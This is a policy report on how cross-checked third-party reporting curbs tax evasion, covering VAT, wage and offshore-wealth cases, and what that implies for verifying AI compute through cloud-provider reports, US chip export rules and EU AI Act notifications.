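Ecuador had much of the data that Chile's tax authority lacked. To deduct its purchases for VAT, a firm had to list them by supplier. Officials could then add up what a company's customers reported buying from it and compare the total with the revenue on its income tax return. They also had card sales, customs data and bank records. The total was a minimum, since households don't file purchase lists. Even so, Carrillo and colleagues found that 24% of company returns showed less revenue than third parties had reported.

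The authority had held the purchase lists in digital form since 2007 but used them only in special cases, such as audits of large companies. In 2011 and 2012 it emailed almost 8,000 notices to firms with discrepancies in past returns and asked them to file corrections. Only 11% to 19% did, depending on the tax year. Some of the emails never arrived. Firms that ignored them were also unlikely to be prosecuted, because Ecuadorian law required the authority to deliver a written notice by hand first, and it lacked the resources to do that.

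In its notices about the 2009 and 2010 returns, the tax authority gave its own figure for the firm's revenue. Firms that raised their declared revenue in response added 93 cents for each dollar of discrepancy, and more than a third of those that filed a correction matched the authority's figure exactly. The notices about 2008 returns mentioned a discrepancy without giving the amount. In response to those, firms added only 36 cents per dollar, so many were probably still under-reporting after the correction.

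The firms also raised their declared costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue. The paper includes a translated sample notice in which the firm had declared $190,500 and the authority had calculated $255,300, a difference of $64,800. A firm that responded at the average rates would have added about $60,000 of revenue and $58,000 of costs, raising its taxable profit by about $2,400.

Some of those costs may have been real. Carrillo and colleagues point out that a firm hiding revenue has a reason to hide purchases too, because auditors look for profits that are suspiciously low compared with sales. They found that 26% of returns showed lower costs than third parties had reported. But they doubt that firms were only correcting careless returns. Over a quarter of the notified firms had originally declared no revenue, and the cost line they raised most often was "Other Administrative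 Costs", which is hard for anyone else to verify. The authority would have had to audit the firms to tell real costs from invented ones, which matching was meant to avoid.

The study compared each firm's return before and after the notice, without a randomly chosen control group. That is reasonable here because firms that received no notice almost never amended old returns. However, the authority had picked firms with large discrepancies, and the 96-cent figure covers only the minority that chose to respond.

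Slemrod and colleagues found a milder version of the same behaviour in the United States, where tax enforcement is much stronger. Since 2011, companies that process card payments have had to send both the IRS and each business a form, the 1099-K, showing the gross amount that business received. About a million of the 23 million sole proprietors received one in the first year, and the income that sole proprietors reported overall did not visibly jump.

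The effect was concentrated in the roughly one in ten recipients whose declared receipts came within 5% of the amount on the form. The most common trades in this group were nail and beauty salons, which take a lot of cash, so a salon that declared only its card receipts probably left some income out. A shop that sells only online may match the form honestly, because it has no other receipts.

In this group, the form raised declared receipts by up to 24% and declared expenses by up to 13%. It also led up to 30% of the group to file a business return for the first time. The percentages for receipts and expenses apply to different totals, so the difference between them doesn't show how much profit changed. Net income is a better guide, and the group's median net income grew only about 2.5 percentage points faster than the year before, which could easily be ordinary variation. The extra expenses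 appeared mainly under "Other Expenses". Slemrod and colleagues had no audit data, so they couldn't establish how many of these expenses were false. They again made a comparison that was not randomised, between these businesses and others for which card payments made up less than half of receipts, and adjusted for differences in earlier growth.

### When the employer and the worker both keep quiet

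The Ecuadorian customers and the American card processors had no obvious reason to help the taxpayer, but employers can have one. If a restaurant pays a waiter partly in cash and reports only the rest, both can gain, and the restaurant's report will match the waiter's.

*Collusive Tax Evasion by Employers and Employees* (Bjørneby, Alstadsæter and Telle, 2018) explains why a firm and a worker in Norway might hide wages together. A firm that hides wages can't deduct them, and in 2014 the deduction was worth 27% of the wages. But the combined tax on wages reached 47.2%, so a firm and a worker, unlike two firms in the middle of a VAT chain, could together gain up to about 20 kroner for every 100 they hid. They could gain more if the firm paid the wages out of hidden sales, because it then lost no deduction.

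Employers and workers needed very little coordination to underreport wages. The Norwegian tax authority fills in workers' tax returns from what employers report, and treats a return as filed if the worker makes no changes by the deadline. A worker whose employer had understated the wage only had to leave the return alone. The two reports of the wage then matched because the second was a copy of the first.

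Inspectors who visit unannounced can count the people at work, but an unregistered worker can claim to have just started. In a series of Danish inspections in 2004, a third of the unregistered workers said it was their first day. From 2014, Norway therefore required restaurants, hairdressers, beauticians and car repair and car care businesses to keep an on-site register of everyone working there at any moment. The researchers and the tax authority used the new rule for an experiment on 2,462 firms in the Oslo region. They randomly assigned 923 firms to unannounced visits and the other 1,539 to a control group, with a higher chance of a visit for firms that the authority considered risky. Inspectors compared the register with the people present and could fine the firm about €1,000, plus €200 for each person missing from the register.

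Firms assigned to a visit later reported 18% more in wages and 22% more employees than the control group. The published version, *Limits to third-party reporting* (Bjorneby, Alstadsaeter and Telle, 2021), gives the same 18%. The effect was larger in small firms, where fewer people know about the arrangement and could report it.

The 18% is a difference in what firms reported after the visits, not a count of hidden wages that inspectors found. It suggests that firms had been leaving wages out before. Some firms might instead have raised illegally low pay because of a visit, but Bjørneby and colleagues think this can't be the main explanation because the number of reported employees rose even more than wages. The figure probably understates the effect of a visit, since inspectors reached only about half of the firms assigned to one. It also doesn't describe Norwegian employers in general, because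 the authority chose trades that it thought had relatively good opportunities to evade, and the main analysis left out the largest tenth of firms.

This helps explain how Danish auditors could find almost no evasion on income reported by third parties while wages went unreported in Oslo. The Danish audits could compare what a taxpayer declared with existing records, while the Norwegian visits checked whether the records matched the people working in the kitchen.

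### Assets and accounts that nobody reports

Money can also move out of the reporting system. According to the EU Tax Observatory's *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (2026), owners once hid more than 90% of offshore financial wealth from the tax authorities. Countries responded with the Common Reporting Standard. Under this standard, banks identify accounts held by foreign residents and report them to their own tax authority, which passes the details to the owner's country. More than 100 countries and territories began applying it from 2017 (*Assessing the coverage of the automatic exchange of information under the CRS*, 2025). According to *When Bankers Become Informants* (2025), the standard and a similar American law together cover close to $17 trillion.

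The standard covers financial assets but not houses. Bomare and Le Guern Herry (2022), in *Will we ever be able to track offshore wealth?*, used UK records of property purchases by foreign companies and found that purchases rose significantly after the standard took effect among companies incorporated in the tax havens most exposed to it. Deposits in offshore centres fell by an estimated 14% between 2014 and 2017, but their owners did not bring the money home. Some of it appears to have gone to the United States, which runs its own reporting scheme and has not joined the standard.

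Congress has since both widened and narrowed the reporting rules. In 2021 it voted to make payment platforms such as PayPal report any business that received more than $600 a year, but the IRS kept postponing the change. A law of July 2025 restored the old limits, so platforms only have to report businesses that receive more than $20,000 a year in more than 200 transactions. The same law raised the threshold for businesses to report payments to contractors from $600 to $2,000, starting with payments made in 2026.

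Third-party reporting now extends to crypto-assets. In January 2026, platforms in the first countries to adopt an international crypto reporting framework began collecting customer data, which governments are due to exchange in 2027. American brokers must report customers' crypto sales made since the start of 2025. For 2025 sales, they had to report only the proceeds, so sellers still stated the original cost themselves, much as Ecuadorian firms could state their own costs. For certain assets sold from 2026, brokers must also report the purchase price.

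### A cloud provider's report on a model developer

A cloud provider is the closest equivalent in AI to an employer or a bank. It knows how many chip-hours it billed a developer, and a regulator could require it to report that number and send the developer a copy. The tax evidence suggests that few developers would then declare less than the provider reported, as long as someone followed up on discrepancies.

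The report would have much less effect on how the developer described those hours. Suppose a developer rents ten million chip-hours and uses six million for one training run and four million to serve customers. If the rules apply only to large training runs, it could declare four million for training and six million for serving, and the total would still match the provider's report. A provider could probably prevent this for large workloads by reporting training and serving separately, but the developer could still describe the training's purpose however it chose.

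One provider's figure is also only a minimum for the compute of a developer that rents from several companies or owns chips itself. The salon example suggests that a developer that knows the regulator has no other data may declare an amount close to the provider's figure. A close match should therefore not reassure a regulator that hasn't checked for other sources of compute.

Independent reporting could be harder to secure for AI compute than for bank interest. Some cloud providers own shares in the developers they serve, and others may depend on one developer for much of their revenue. Such providers have more to lose than a bank does if their report gets a customer into trouble. But collusion is riskier in a large firm, and the biggest cloud providers employ many thousands of people. By that reasoning, small chip resellers are a greater worry. A regulator should also avoid sending buyers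 a form prefilled with the seller's figures, because a buyer with something to hide could simply leave them unchanged.

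## How is cross-checked tax reporting evaded, and what has reduced the evasion?

Evaders can defeat a cross-check by preventing a second report from being filed, by paying a fake firm to file one, or by charging the tax and disappearing before the government collects it. They can also keep transactions below the size at which the rules apply. Tax authorities counter each method differently, and the evidence is much stronger for some countermeasures than for others.

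| How evaders defeat the check | What the authority sees | Main countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody files a second report | One report or none | Collecting the tax at one stage; audits near the final sale |
| A fake firm supplies the second report | An invoice that supports the buyer's claim | Registration checks; challenging the buyer; refusing suspicious credits |
| The seller charges the tax and disappears | Invoices that match, and an unpaid bill | Reverse charge; withholding; joint liability |
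| Firms keep or split activity below a threshold | Nothing, or many small transactions | Adding up linked firms and transactions |

### Chains of unregistered firms

Cash sales to households escape the cross-check, and whole chains of unregistered firms can escape it too. A furniture maker that isn't registered for VAT can't claim a credit for the tax on its timber, so it prefers to buy from an unregistered timber yard, which charges no tax. A registered hotel avoids buying from the furniture maker because it wants invoices it can use to claim credits.

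De Paula and Scheinkman (2010), in *Value-Added Taxes, Chain Effects, and Informality*, predicted this sorting with a model and tested it on a survey of firms in Brazil. Firms with informal suppliers or customers were more likely to be informal themselves, and firms were more likely to be formal where enforcement was stricter on the businesses they bought from or sold to. The VAT credit probably pushes firms into separate chains, because in an earlier version of the work, *The Informal Sector*, de Paula and Scheinkman (2007) found that the pattern vanished in sectors where the credit system did not apply. Informal firms clustering in the same trades and neighbourhoods could also produce the correlations, but neighbourhoods can't easily explain why the pattern vanished in those sectors.

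In some Brazilian sectors, the state collects the tax for the whole chain at a single stage, such as manufacturing. This suits products that a few large factories make and thousands of small shops sell. The drawbacks are that later buyers no longer need invoices and the authority has to estimate what the final customer will pay.

### Invoices for goods that nobody supplied

An invoice mill supplies the second report that a buyer needs to pass a cross-check. In Ecuador, fake companies that the tax authority called ghost firms sold receipts for purchases that never took place. Buyers entered these in their purchase lists and used them to reduce their VAT and income tax. *Ghosting the Tax Authority* (Carrillo, Donaldson and colleagues, 2023), the most detailed study of these buyers, found that over 7,000 firms used such receipts in 2015, or 4.7% of those that could have. On average, the receipts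 made up 14% of the value of these firms' purchases. These are minimum figures, because they cover only the 811 ghost firms that the authority had identified.

The buyers were mostly established businesses. Their median revenue was $568,000, compared with $111,000 for firms with no identified ghost supplier, and larger firms were more likely to buy fake receipts. Ten ghost suppliers issued a quarter of all the fake receipts.

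A ghost usually files no tax return, or one that shows very little income, even though other firms list it as a major supplier. The authority looked for this combination, then tried to contact the suspects at their registered addresses and by email. It published the names of those it couldn't reach and let them prove they existed. About 7% of the suspects came off the list during this process, so the search initially caught some real firms.

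Finding a ghost doesn't bring in much money, since its registered owner may be a shell company, a dead person or a victim of identity theft. From 2016, the authority therefore wrote to the ghosts' customers. It told 1,589 companies which deductions it had rejected and gave them ten business days to file corrections. Only a quarter of the notices led companies to reduce the costs they had claimed, but those corrections added $20.6 million in income tax within three months. Once the authority had its list of ghosts, sending the notices cost almost nothing.

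The firms that responded cut their claimed costs in the disputed categories by 98 cents for every dollar challenged in the notice. They partly offset this by claiming more for labour, inventory and finance, so the net cut was 72 cents. Ecuador's earlier notices about hidden revenue were far less effective, because firms largely offset those corrections by claiming extra costs. Carrillo and colleagues suggest that firms avoided offsetting the new corrections with lower reported revenue because their customers' purchase lists would have exposed them.

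Like the earlier study, this one had no randomly chosen control group, though firms that received no notice rarely made such corrections. The authority picked companies with large fake deductions, so writing to companies with smaller ones would probably raise less per letter. Ghost firms could also adapt by closing sooner and reopening under other names.

In Pakistan, many of the buyers were exporters. An exporter charges no VAT on its foreign sales but reclaims the VAT on its purchases, so it can use a fake purchase invoice to get a cash refund from the government. Waseem (2023), in *Overclaimed refunds, undeclared sales, and invoice mills*, used a large tax cut in five major industries to estimate evasion there at 31% to 46% of potential revenue. Overclaimed refunds were an important part of this evasion.

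Indian cases from the autumn of 2026 follow the same pattern. India's VAT is the Goods and Services Tax (GST), and a crore is ten million. Officials in Delhi arrested a steel trader whose firm had allegedly claimed Rs 25.22 crore of credit on Rs 140.14 crore of bogus invoices, according to IANS's *Fake GST credit scam* (2026). Several of the suppliers did not exist. IANS's *DGGI busts Rs 88 crore GST refund fraud linked to cigarette syndicate* (2026) describes shell companies that allegedly obtained invoices for branded cigarettes they never received, shipped substandard ones to a special economic zone, and claimed refunds. The largest case, in Punjab, involved 62 linked firms and Rs 429.30 crore, and began when officials stopped a vehicle, according to Rediff's *Punjab Cracks Down On Massive GST Evasion Racket* (2026). These are allegations in individual cases and give no national total.

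### Keeping each transaction below a limit

Ecuador requires firms to make payments of more than $5,000 by bank transfer, cheque or card. The ghost invoices clustered just below that amount, and very few were above it. For a larger invoice, the buyer would have had to send real money to a traceable account and trust the ghost firm to return it. Below the limit, the ghost firm could issue an invoice without any money changing hands. A firm that wanted $20,000 of false costs could get five invoices of $4,000 each.

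The same firms' purchases from real suppliers showed no comparable cluster, which suggests that the limit had little effect on ordinary trade. Of the purchases from ghosts, 6.5% were exact multiples of $500, compared with 0.7% of purchases from other suppliers. Purchases from ghosts were also twice as common in December as in a typical month in the first half of the year, presumably because by then firms knew how much profit they wanted to hide. A tax authority could use all of these patterns to find ghosts. An invoice mill could easily switch to less round amounts and earlier dates, but getting around the $5,000 limit would be harder, because avoiding the cluster means either using a bank or issuing many more receipts.

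Businesses can also avoid VAT registration by splitting up. The registration threshold usually applies to each business separately, so a café owner might put the kitchen in one company and the bar in another and register neither. British law allows officials to treat artificially separated businesses as one, but they first have to find out who owns each company, and a fraudster can hide this by putting the second company in a cousin's name.

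### A trader that charges the tax and disappears

Missing trader fraud can succeed even when every invoice is accurate. Suppose firm A is in one EU country, and firms B, C and D are in another, where VAT is 20%. A sells a box of earbuds to B across the border. B sells it to C, C sells it to D, and D sells it back to A.

| Sale | Price before tax | VAT on the invoice | What the seller owes | What happens |
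|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B, across the border | 100 | 0 | 0 | Nothing is due |
| B to C | 100 | 20 | 20 | B disappears and pays nothing |
| C to D | 110 | 22 | 22 − 20 = 2 | C pays 2 |
| D to A, across the border | 110 | 0 | 0 − 22 = −22 | The government refunds 22 |
| Government's total | | | 0 | −20 |

If B had paid, the government would have ended up with zero, which is correct for goods that left the country. Because B disappeared, the government lost 20. If the same people control all four firms, the payments between the firms cancel out and those people are 20 richer. A can then sell the same box to a replacement for B, which is why investigators call the scheme a carousel.

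Every invoice in the table can match. C's purchase record and B's invoice both show 20 of VAT. B could even file a correct return showing that it owes 20 and then fail to pay. A computer that compares the reports would find no mismatch, because the reports are true. C may be an honest business that knows nothing about the fraud.

The zero rate on exports makes this profitable in two ways. First, B paid no VAT when it bought the earbuds, so it keeps the full 20 of VAT it charged. In the chip example in the first section, the server builder charged 30 of VAT but had already paid the chip seller 20, so it would have gained only 10 by disappearing. Second, when D exports the earbuds, the government has to pay out money it never received.

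Countries tax exports at zero so that goods carry only the VAT of the country where people consume them. Shah (2023), in *Using Computerized Information to Enforce VAT*, points out that most developing countries collect VAT at the border on every import, which prevents importers from getting goods without paying VAT upfront. The EU doesn't do this for goods from other member states. The importer only has to declare the VAT on its return, where it can claim the same amount as a credit. Border collection doesn't stop fake firms from selling domestic invoices and disappearing, and Pakistan had many such firms.

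### How much it costs

*VAT Compliance Gap Due to Missing Trader Intra-Community (MTIC) Fraud*, the source of the estimate Peeters presented, puts missing trader losses at an average of €12.5 billion to €32.8 billion a year from 2010 to 2023, or 9% to 24% of all uncollected VAT in the EU. It cross-checks the exports one member state records against the imports its trading partner records, and uses machine learning to help identify the differences that look like fraud. Trade statistics also disagree for innocent reasons, so the wide range is understandable. An older estimate of €50–60 billion is probably too high, and van der Hel-van Dijk and Griffioen (2025) argue in *Intra-Community VAT Fraud* that the methods behind it were flawed.

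The European Public Prosecutor's Office (EPPO), which prosecutes crimes against the EU's finances, had 981 open VAT and customs fraud cases at the end of 2025, with estimated damage of €45 billion, according to its *Customs and VAT fraud are reshaping the criminal ecosystem in the EU* (2026). This figure isn't comparable with the annual estimate, because it includes customs fraud and a single case may cover many years. Recovery is slow. Across all its cases, including subsidy fraud, EPPO estimated damage of €67 billion, and it froze €289 million of assets during 2025.

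The largest VAT investigation by the European Public Prosecutor's Office (EPPO), Admiral, concerns fraud in the sale of electronic goods that caused an estimated €2.9 billion of damage. EPPO's *Investigation Admiral* (2025) reports the first verdicts. A Lisbon court convicted ten people and 13 companies, and sentenced the three main organisers to between seven and eight years in prison. Those convicted also included someone who had recruited straw men to front the companies and a bank employee who ignored money-laundering rules in return for payment. Investigators then found Baltic and Greek syndicates that partly used the same organisation. EPPO says the Baltic syndicate alone caused an estimated €297 million of damage.

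The person who fronts a missing trader may risk much less. *First EPPO Verdict in Dutch Court* (Riehle, 2025) reports that a Dutch court sentenced the former director of one such company to 197 days in prison, 180 of them suspended, for his part in a fraud that cost over €40 million.

### Moving the tax to the buyer

The most direct remedy is to stop the missing trader from handling the tax. Under a reverse charge, C accounts for the VAT on its purchase from B, declaring 20 as tax due and claiming 20 as a credit. B collects no tax, so it gains nothing by disappearing. D's refund also falls to zero if the reverse charge covers its purchase from C.

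Extending the domestic reverse charge to all sales between businesses would defeat much of the purpose of a VAT. In the chip example, the government would collect nothing from the chip seller or the server builder and would have to collect the whole 50 on the last sale, as under a retail sales tax. EU countries have therefore mostly applied the reverse charge to goods that fraudsters favour. These have included mobile phones and computer chips, which are small, expensive and easy to send around in circles.

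When a remedy covers only particular goods, fraudsters can switch to others. In 2008 and 2009, they turned to carbon emission permits, which they could trade electronically without shipping anything. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated the loss at about €5 billion. It also reported that trading in France, the Netherlands, Britain and Spain had fallen by up to 90% after they changed their tax rules for permits. The fraud continued in Germany into 2010, until Germany changed its rules too.

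Recent cases also cover a wide range of products. A Munich investigation led to convictions over a €100 million carousel in internet telephony, a service that involves no physical shipments, according to VATupdate (2025). Eurojust's *Authorities target EUR 153 million VAT fraud scheme* (2026) describes a suspected fraud on fuel. Earbuds remain popular with fraudsters, and the suspects in The Brussels Times' *€20 million VAT fraud linked to wireless earbuds exposed in EU-wide probe* (2026) allegedly used shell companies to simulate whole supply chains. These cases show that many products can be used for this fraud, but not how much fraud a reverse charge prevented or merely moved elsewhere.

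Fraudsters can also change how they route transactions. VATCalc's *EU VAT fraud accounts for half all €25bn budget losses* quotes EPPO as saying that more fragmented, linear schemes are replacing the traditional carousel. An EU prosecutor has described Ireland, one of three member states that have not joined EPPO, as a hub for shell companies in cross-border tax fraud (The Irish Times, *Ireland a hub for shell companies facilitating cross-border tax frauds*, 2026). This does not show that the shell companies chose Ireland because it is outside EPPO, and the prosecutor has an obvious interest in Ireland joining.

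Withholding is a milder version of the same idea. The buyer pays the price to the seller and sends the VAT to the government or to a restricted account. Italy has used this for sales to public bodies since 2015, and Poland made it compulsory in 2019 for large invoices in trades it considered risky. The seller still declares the tax, and the government collects some at each stage. But honest sellers lose the use of the VAT until they next settle with the tax authority, which can hurt a business with thin margins.

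### Making the buyer care about the supplier

Joint liability gives a buyer a reason to care whether its supplier pays the tax. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2006 that a buyer loses its credit if it knew, or should have known, that its purchase was part of a VAT fraud. In the earbuds example, the government could refuse C's credit of 20 if it proved that C should have suspected fraud. Ecuador's notices are the best evidence that pursuing buyers brings in revenue, though they concerned purchases that never happened rather than real goods bought from a dishonest seller.

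Indian law goes further and makes the buyer's credit depend on whether the supplier has paid. That closes the gap in the cross-check, but it is much harder for a buyer to find out whether a supplier has paid its taxes than to look up its registration. If the government can't tell either, making the customer responsible mostly shifts the loss to someone easier to find. In November 2026, Indian officials proposed a change to protect the credits of genuine buyers while tightening the rules on fake invoices (Rao 2026, *GST law amendment*). The draft also addresses limitations in how the present system verifies payment.

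Registration checks are meant to keep fake suppliers out. India had 16.5 million registered taxpayers in May 2026 and now uses data analysis to pick out risky applicants, according to IANS's *AI, data analytics power GST enforcement as taxpayer base crosses 1.65 crore* (2026). In the Delhi steel case, officials visited the suppliers' addresses and found no real business at some of them. Visiting 16.5 million addresses is impractical, and Shah warns that making registration more expensive would also burden genuine new firms.

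### Refusing a credit before paying it

Pakistan provides the best evidence on stopping fake credits early. Its tax authority already had software, called CREST, that checked invoices against other records, including import records and income tax returns, and could trace a purchase several steps up the supply chain. Until 2013, the authority could use CREST's findings to refuse a credit directly only when a firm claimed a refund. For other firms, it had to open an audit.

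Shah explains why the audits were so ineffective by separating the chance of catching a firm from the chance of recovering the money. Officials audited no more than 5% of firms a year, and may have recovered as little as 2% of the tax they then demanded. Suppose that every audit finds the fraud and that the penalty equals the tax evaded. A firm that claimed 100 in fake credit would owe 200 if audited, but its expected payment would be 0.05 × 0.02 × 200, or 0.2. Even if the authority audited every firm, the expected payment would be only 4. More matching and more audits would therefore achieve little on their own.

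From July 2013, the authority could refuse any credit that CREST marked as invalid, and the firm had to show that its invoice was genuine. Shah compared the affected firms with exporters, whose refund claims CREST already covered. Credits claimed on domestic purchases fell by half, or about $860 million. They fell by 30% among manufacturers and 70% among other firms. Thirteen percent of the affected firms stopped claiming credits, and three quarters of those also reported no sales, which is consistent with their being invoice mills that had lost their business.

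The fall in credits overstates the government's gain, because many of the fake firms had been passing the same credits to one another. Shah's lower estimate is a 10% rise in net VAT revenue, which is still large for a change in one rule. The exporters are an imperfect comparison group because they were much bigger than the other firms, but the two groups' claims had moved in parallel for almost five years before the reform. Firms also didn't switch to claiming more credit on imports. Shah works for Pakistan's tax authority as well as at Oxford, and the study is a working paper, so an independent replication would be valuable.

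Government auditors still found PKR 123.59 billion of fraud in the two financial years to mid-2024, based on invoices from suspended and blacklisted firms, according to Raza's *Audits unmask PKR 123.59 billion sales tax fraud*. A blacklist is among the easiest records to check automatically, so either the system was not checking it properly or officials were not acting on the results.

### Electronic invoices in the EU

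Under invoice clearance, a seller must send an invoice through a government system before it counts as valid. Poland began requiring this in February 2026, starting with its largest companies. Belgium began requiring electronic invoices between businesses in January 2026, but firms send them to each other without first passing them through the tax authority. French law requires large and medium-sized companies, from September 2026, to issue electronic invoices through approved platforms, which forward data to the tax authority.

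The EU's VAT in the Digital Age rules, which member states adopted in March 2025, will extend electronic reporting to trade between countries. From July 2030, a business that sells to a business in another member state will have to issue an electronic invoice within ten days of the sale and report its details. Firms now send periodic lists of such sales. In the earbuds example, B's tax authority could learn of A's sale within days, while B was still trading.

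Clearance prevents a seller from issuing one version of an invoice and reporting another, and a buyer from inventing an invoice number. But a registered ghost firm can still send a valid electronic invoice for goods that don't exist, and B can have its invoice cleared and then fail to pay. CREST went further by checking whether the supply chain behind an invoice was plausible, and the authority could refuse the credit on that basis.

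Faster reports also help less when the authority is slow to act. According to a summary by VATupdate (2025), a European Commission report found that the EU's anti-fraud network already identifies cross-border VAT fraud effectively, but that national authorities are often too slow to cancel the VAT numbers involved. If officials take three months to cancel B's number, learning about A's sale within ten days may not prevent much of the loss.

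## Which AI compute and usage reports exist, and can any be compared with one another?

A tax authority that matches invoices has both the buyer's and the seller's records of the same sale, but AI regulators seldom have both sides. As of December 2026, chip exporters, data centres and model developers all have to report something to some government, but they mostly report different things to different agencies. Only a few pairs of reports describe the same transfer, and no government has said that it routinely compares any of them.

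### Chip shipments

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers export controls on AI chips. A company that ships controlled chips out of the United States files an electronic declaration with the buyer's name, the destination, the quantity, the value and any licence number. The importer files its own declaration with customs in the destination country. In principle, the two declarations resemble the seller's and buyer's records of a VAT sale, and governments can choose to share them. Since 1990, the US and Canada have compiled most of their statistics on exports to each other from the other country's import records.

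Shipments of AI chips often have no American export declaration to compare with the importer's declaration. TSMC makes most advanced chips in Taiwan, and a server shipped from there to Malaysia never passes through an American port, so nobody files one, even though US export controls still apply. The importer's declaration is also vague, because customs codes group AI servers with many other computers.

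BIS can get closer to a matched pair of reports through its Data Center Validated End User programme, which began in October 2024. BIS vets an overseas data centre in advance, and suppliers can then ship chips to it without a separate licence for each sale. The data centre must accept on-site reviews and report to BIS every six months. BIS could compare these reports with suppliers' shipping records, and the data centre has a reason to report properly because BIS can withdraw its approval. But the programme is voluntary, and a data centre with something to hide is unlikely to apply.

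Further up the supply chain, BIS collects reports from chip factories. A Chinese designer might describe an AI chip as something less powerful when ordering it from a foreign factory. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore requires the factory to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips. The factory can overcome the presumption if BIS has approved or authorised the designer, if the factory packages the chip outside the embargoed countries and attests to the chip's capabilities, or if an approved packaging company handles it. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, all these routes involve attestations and reports to BIS, so the agency gets an account of the chip from a company other than its designer. In November 2026, BIS narrowed the routes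 for designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips.

BIS also attaches reporting duties to individual licences. For example, the government said that licences for certain Middle Eastern countries would carry "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (Morgan Lewis, *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects*, 2026).

A January 2026 rule on chip sales to China set more specific conditions. Applicants had to list remote users based in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. The recipient had to verify its customers' identities through know-your-customer (KYC) checks, so that unauthorised parties could not use the chips remotely. BIS also required an independent laboratory to test every shipment before it left the United States. Shipments from other countries still faced a presumption of denial (Federal Register, 2026), so an approved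 chip would normally pass through an American port and generate an export declaration. The laboratory could confirm the chips' capabilities, but not who used them after they arrived.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced AI chips could often rent them in another country. BIS held in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS's interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November and greatly narrows that exemption.

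A supplier now needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the data centre will provide a significant volume of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This includes subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

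The rule measures compute in total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. It defines a significant volume as more than 12,000,000 TPP. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, lists the speed of an Nvidia H100 as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Each H100 therefore has a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, and a data centre would cross the threshold by providing 758 of them.

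An operator can't avoid the threshold just by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule adds up compute across "linked data centers", which share resources and balance workloads over a network. But a customer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers. No provider would cross the threshold, and none would necessarily know about the other nine. An authority could find the total of 7,000 only if it had all ten customer lists or a truthful report from the customer.

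Under the rule, data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must all investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership by parties in the embargoed countries. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes earlier BIS guidance that already required exporters to find out where a customer is and where its ultimate parent has its headquarters.

Each company keeps its own records of these checks, and BIS sees few of them unless the company applies for a licence or is investigated. A data centre that concludes it has no customers from embargoed countries has no reason to apply. US export law counts deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge, so ignorance is not a complete defence, but BIS still has to discover that the data centre's conclusion was wrong.

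The rule also covers chips already in place. A data centre needs a licence if a change of customers after the chips arrive puts it over the threshold. One that was already over the threshold when BIS published the rule must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of those earlier arrangements contestable. BIS is taking comments until 19 January, so the details could change.

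### Reports on chips for five countries

The same rule created a new shipment report. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that buyers will divert them. Chips for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the US are exempt if the parties meet certain reporting requirements.

Accounts differ on who has to report. Morrison Foerster names the exporter, or whoever else transfers the chips. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describes monthly reports by the US-headquartered buyers. The law firm is probably right about who files, because it distinguishes the party transferring the chips from the buyer who qualifies for the exemption. In that case, BIS receives the seller's report but no matching statement from the buyer that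 the chips arrived. If the buyers file instead, BIS could compare their reports with US export declarations, at least for chips shipped from the United States.

Either way, the buyer gains something from the report. An American cloud company building a data centre in Malaysia needs it to receive chips without a licence, so it has reason to insist that somebody files one, much as a VAT-registered firm insists on an invoice. This exemption is the closest thing to an input credit in the current AI rules, but it gives the buyer much less reason to care whether every detail is correct. A wrong figure on a VAT invoice changes the buyer's credit, while a chip report that names the wrong building would still support the exemption until someone noticed.

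Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament in December 2026 that officials were struggling to enforce the new rules because they had no proper records of chip customers in the country, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). He said Malaysia had asked the United States for the names of the importing companies.

Malaysian officials can visit a warehouse in Malaysia much more easily than BIS can, but they don't know which warehouses to visit. BIS has pressured governments in this position by listing possible penalties for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and tighter licensing. Malaysia therefore has a reason to match the records, provided the United States shares its half of them.

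### What model developers report

Developers report mainly on their models. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has reached, or will reach, 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. Developers must also document each general-purpose model's training compute, training time and energy consumption, and give this to the Commission's AI Office on request, though some open-source models below the threshold are exempt from the documentation. These duties began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 for models that were already on the market. The Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026.

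Energy use could be a useful check on reported compute because an electricity supplier measures it independently. But a developer that doesn't know how much energy its model used may estimate it from the computing resources. If the developer understates its compute by half, the energy estimate also falls by half, and the two figures still agree. The Norwegian tax returns that copied the employer's wage figure had the same problem.

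A separate EU rule requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy use every year. The operator is often a different company from the developer, but its figures cover a whole building. To compare them with a developer's figure for one model, the Commission would need to know which buildings the developer used, for how long, and what else was running there. The AI Act doesn't require cloud providers to supply that information.

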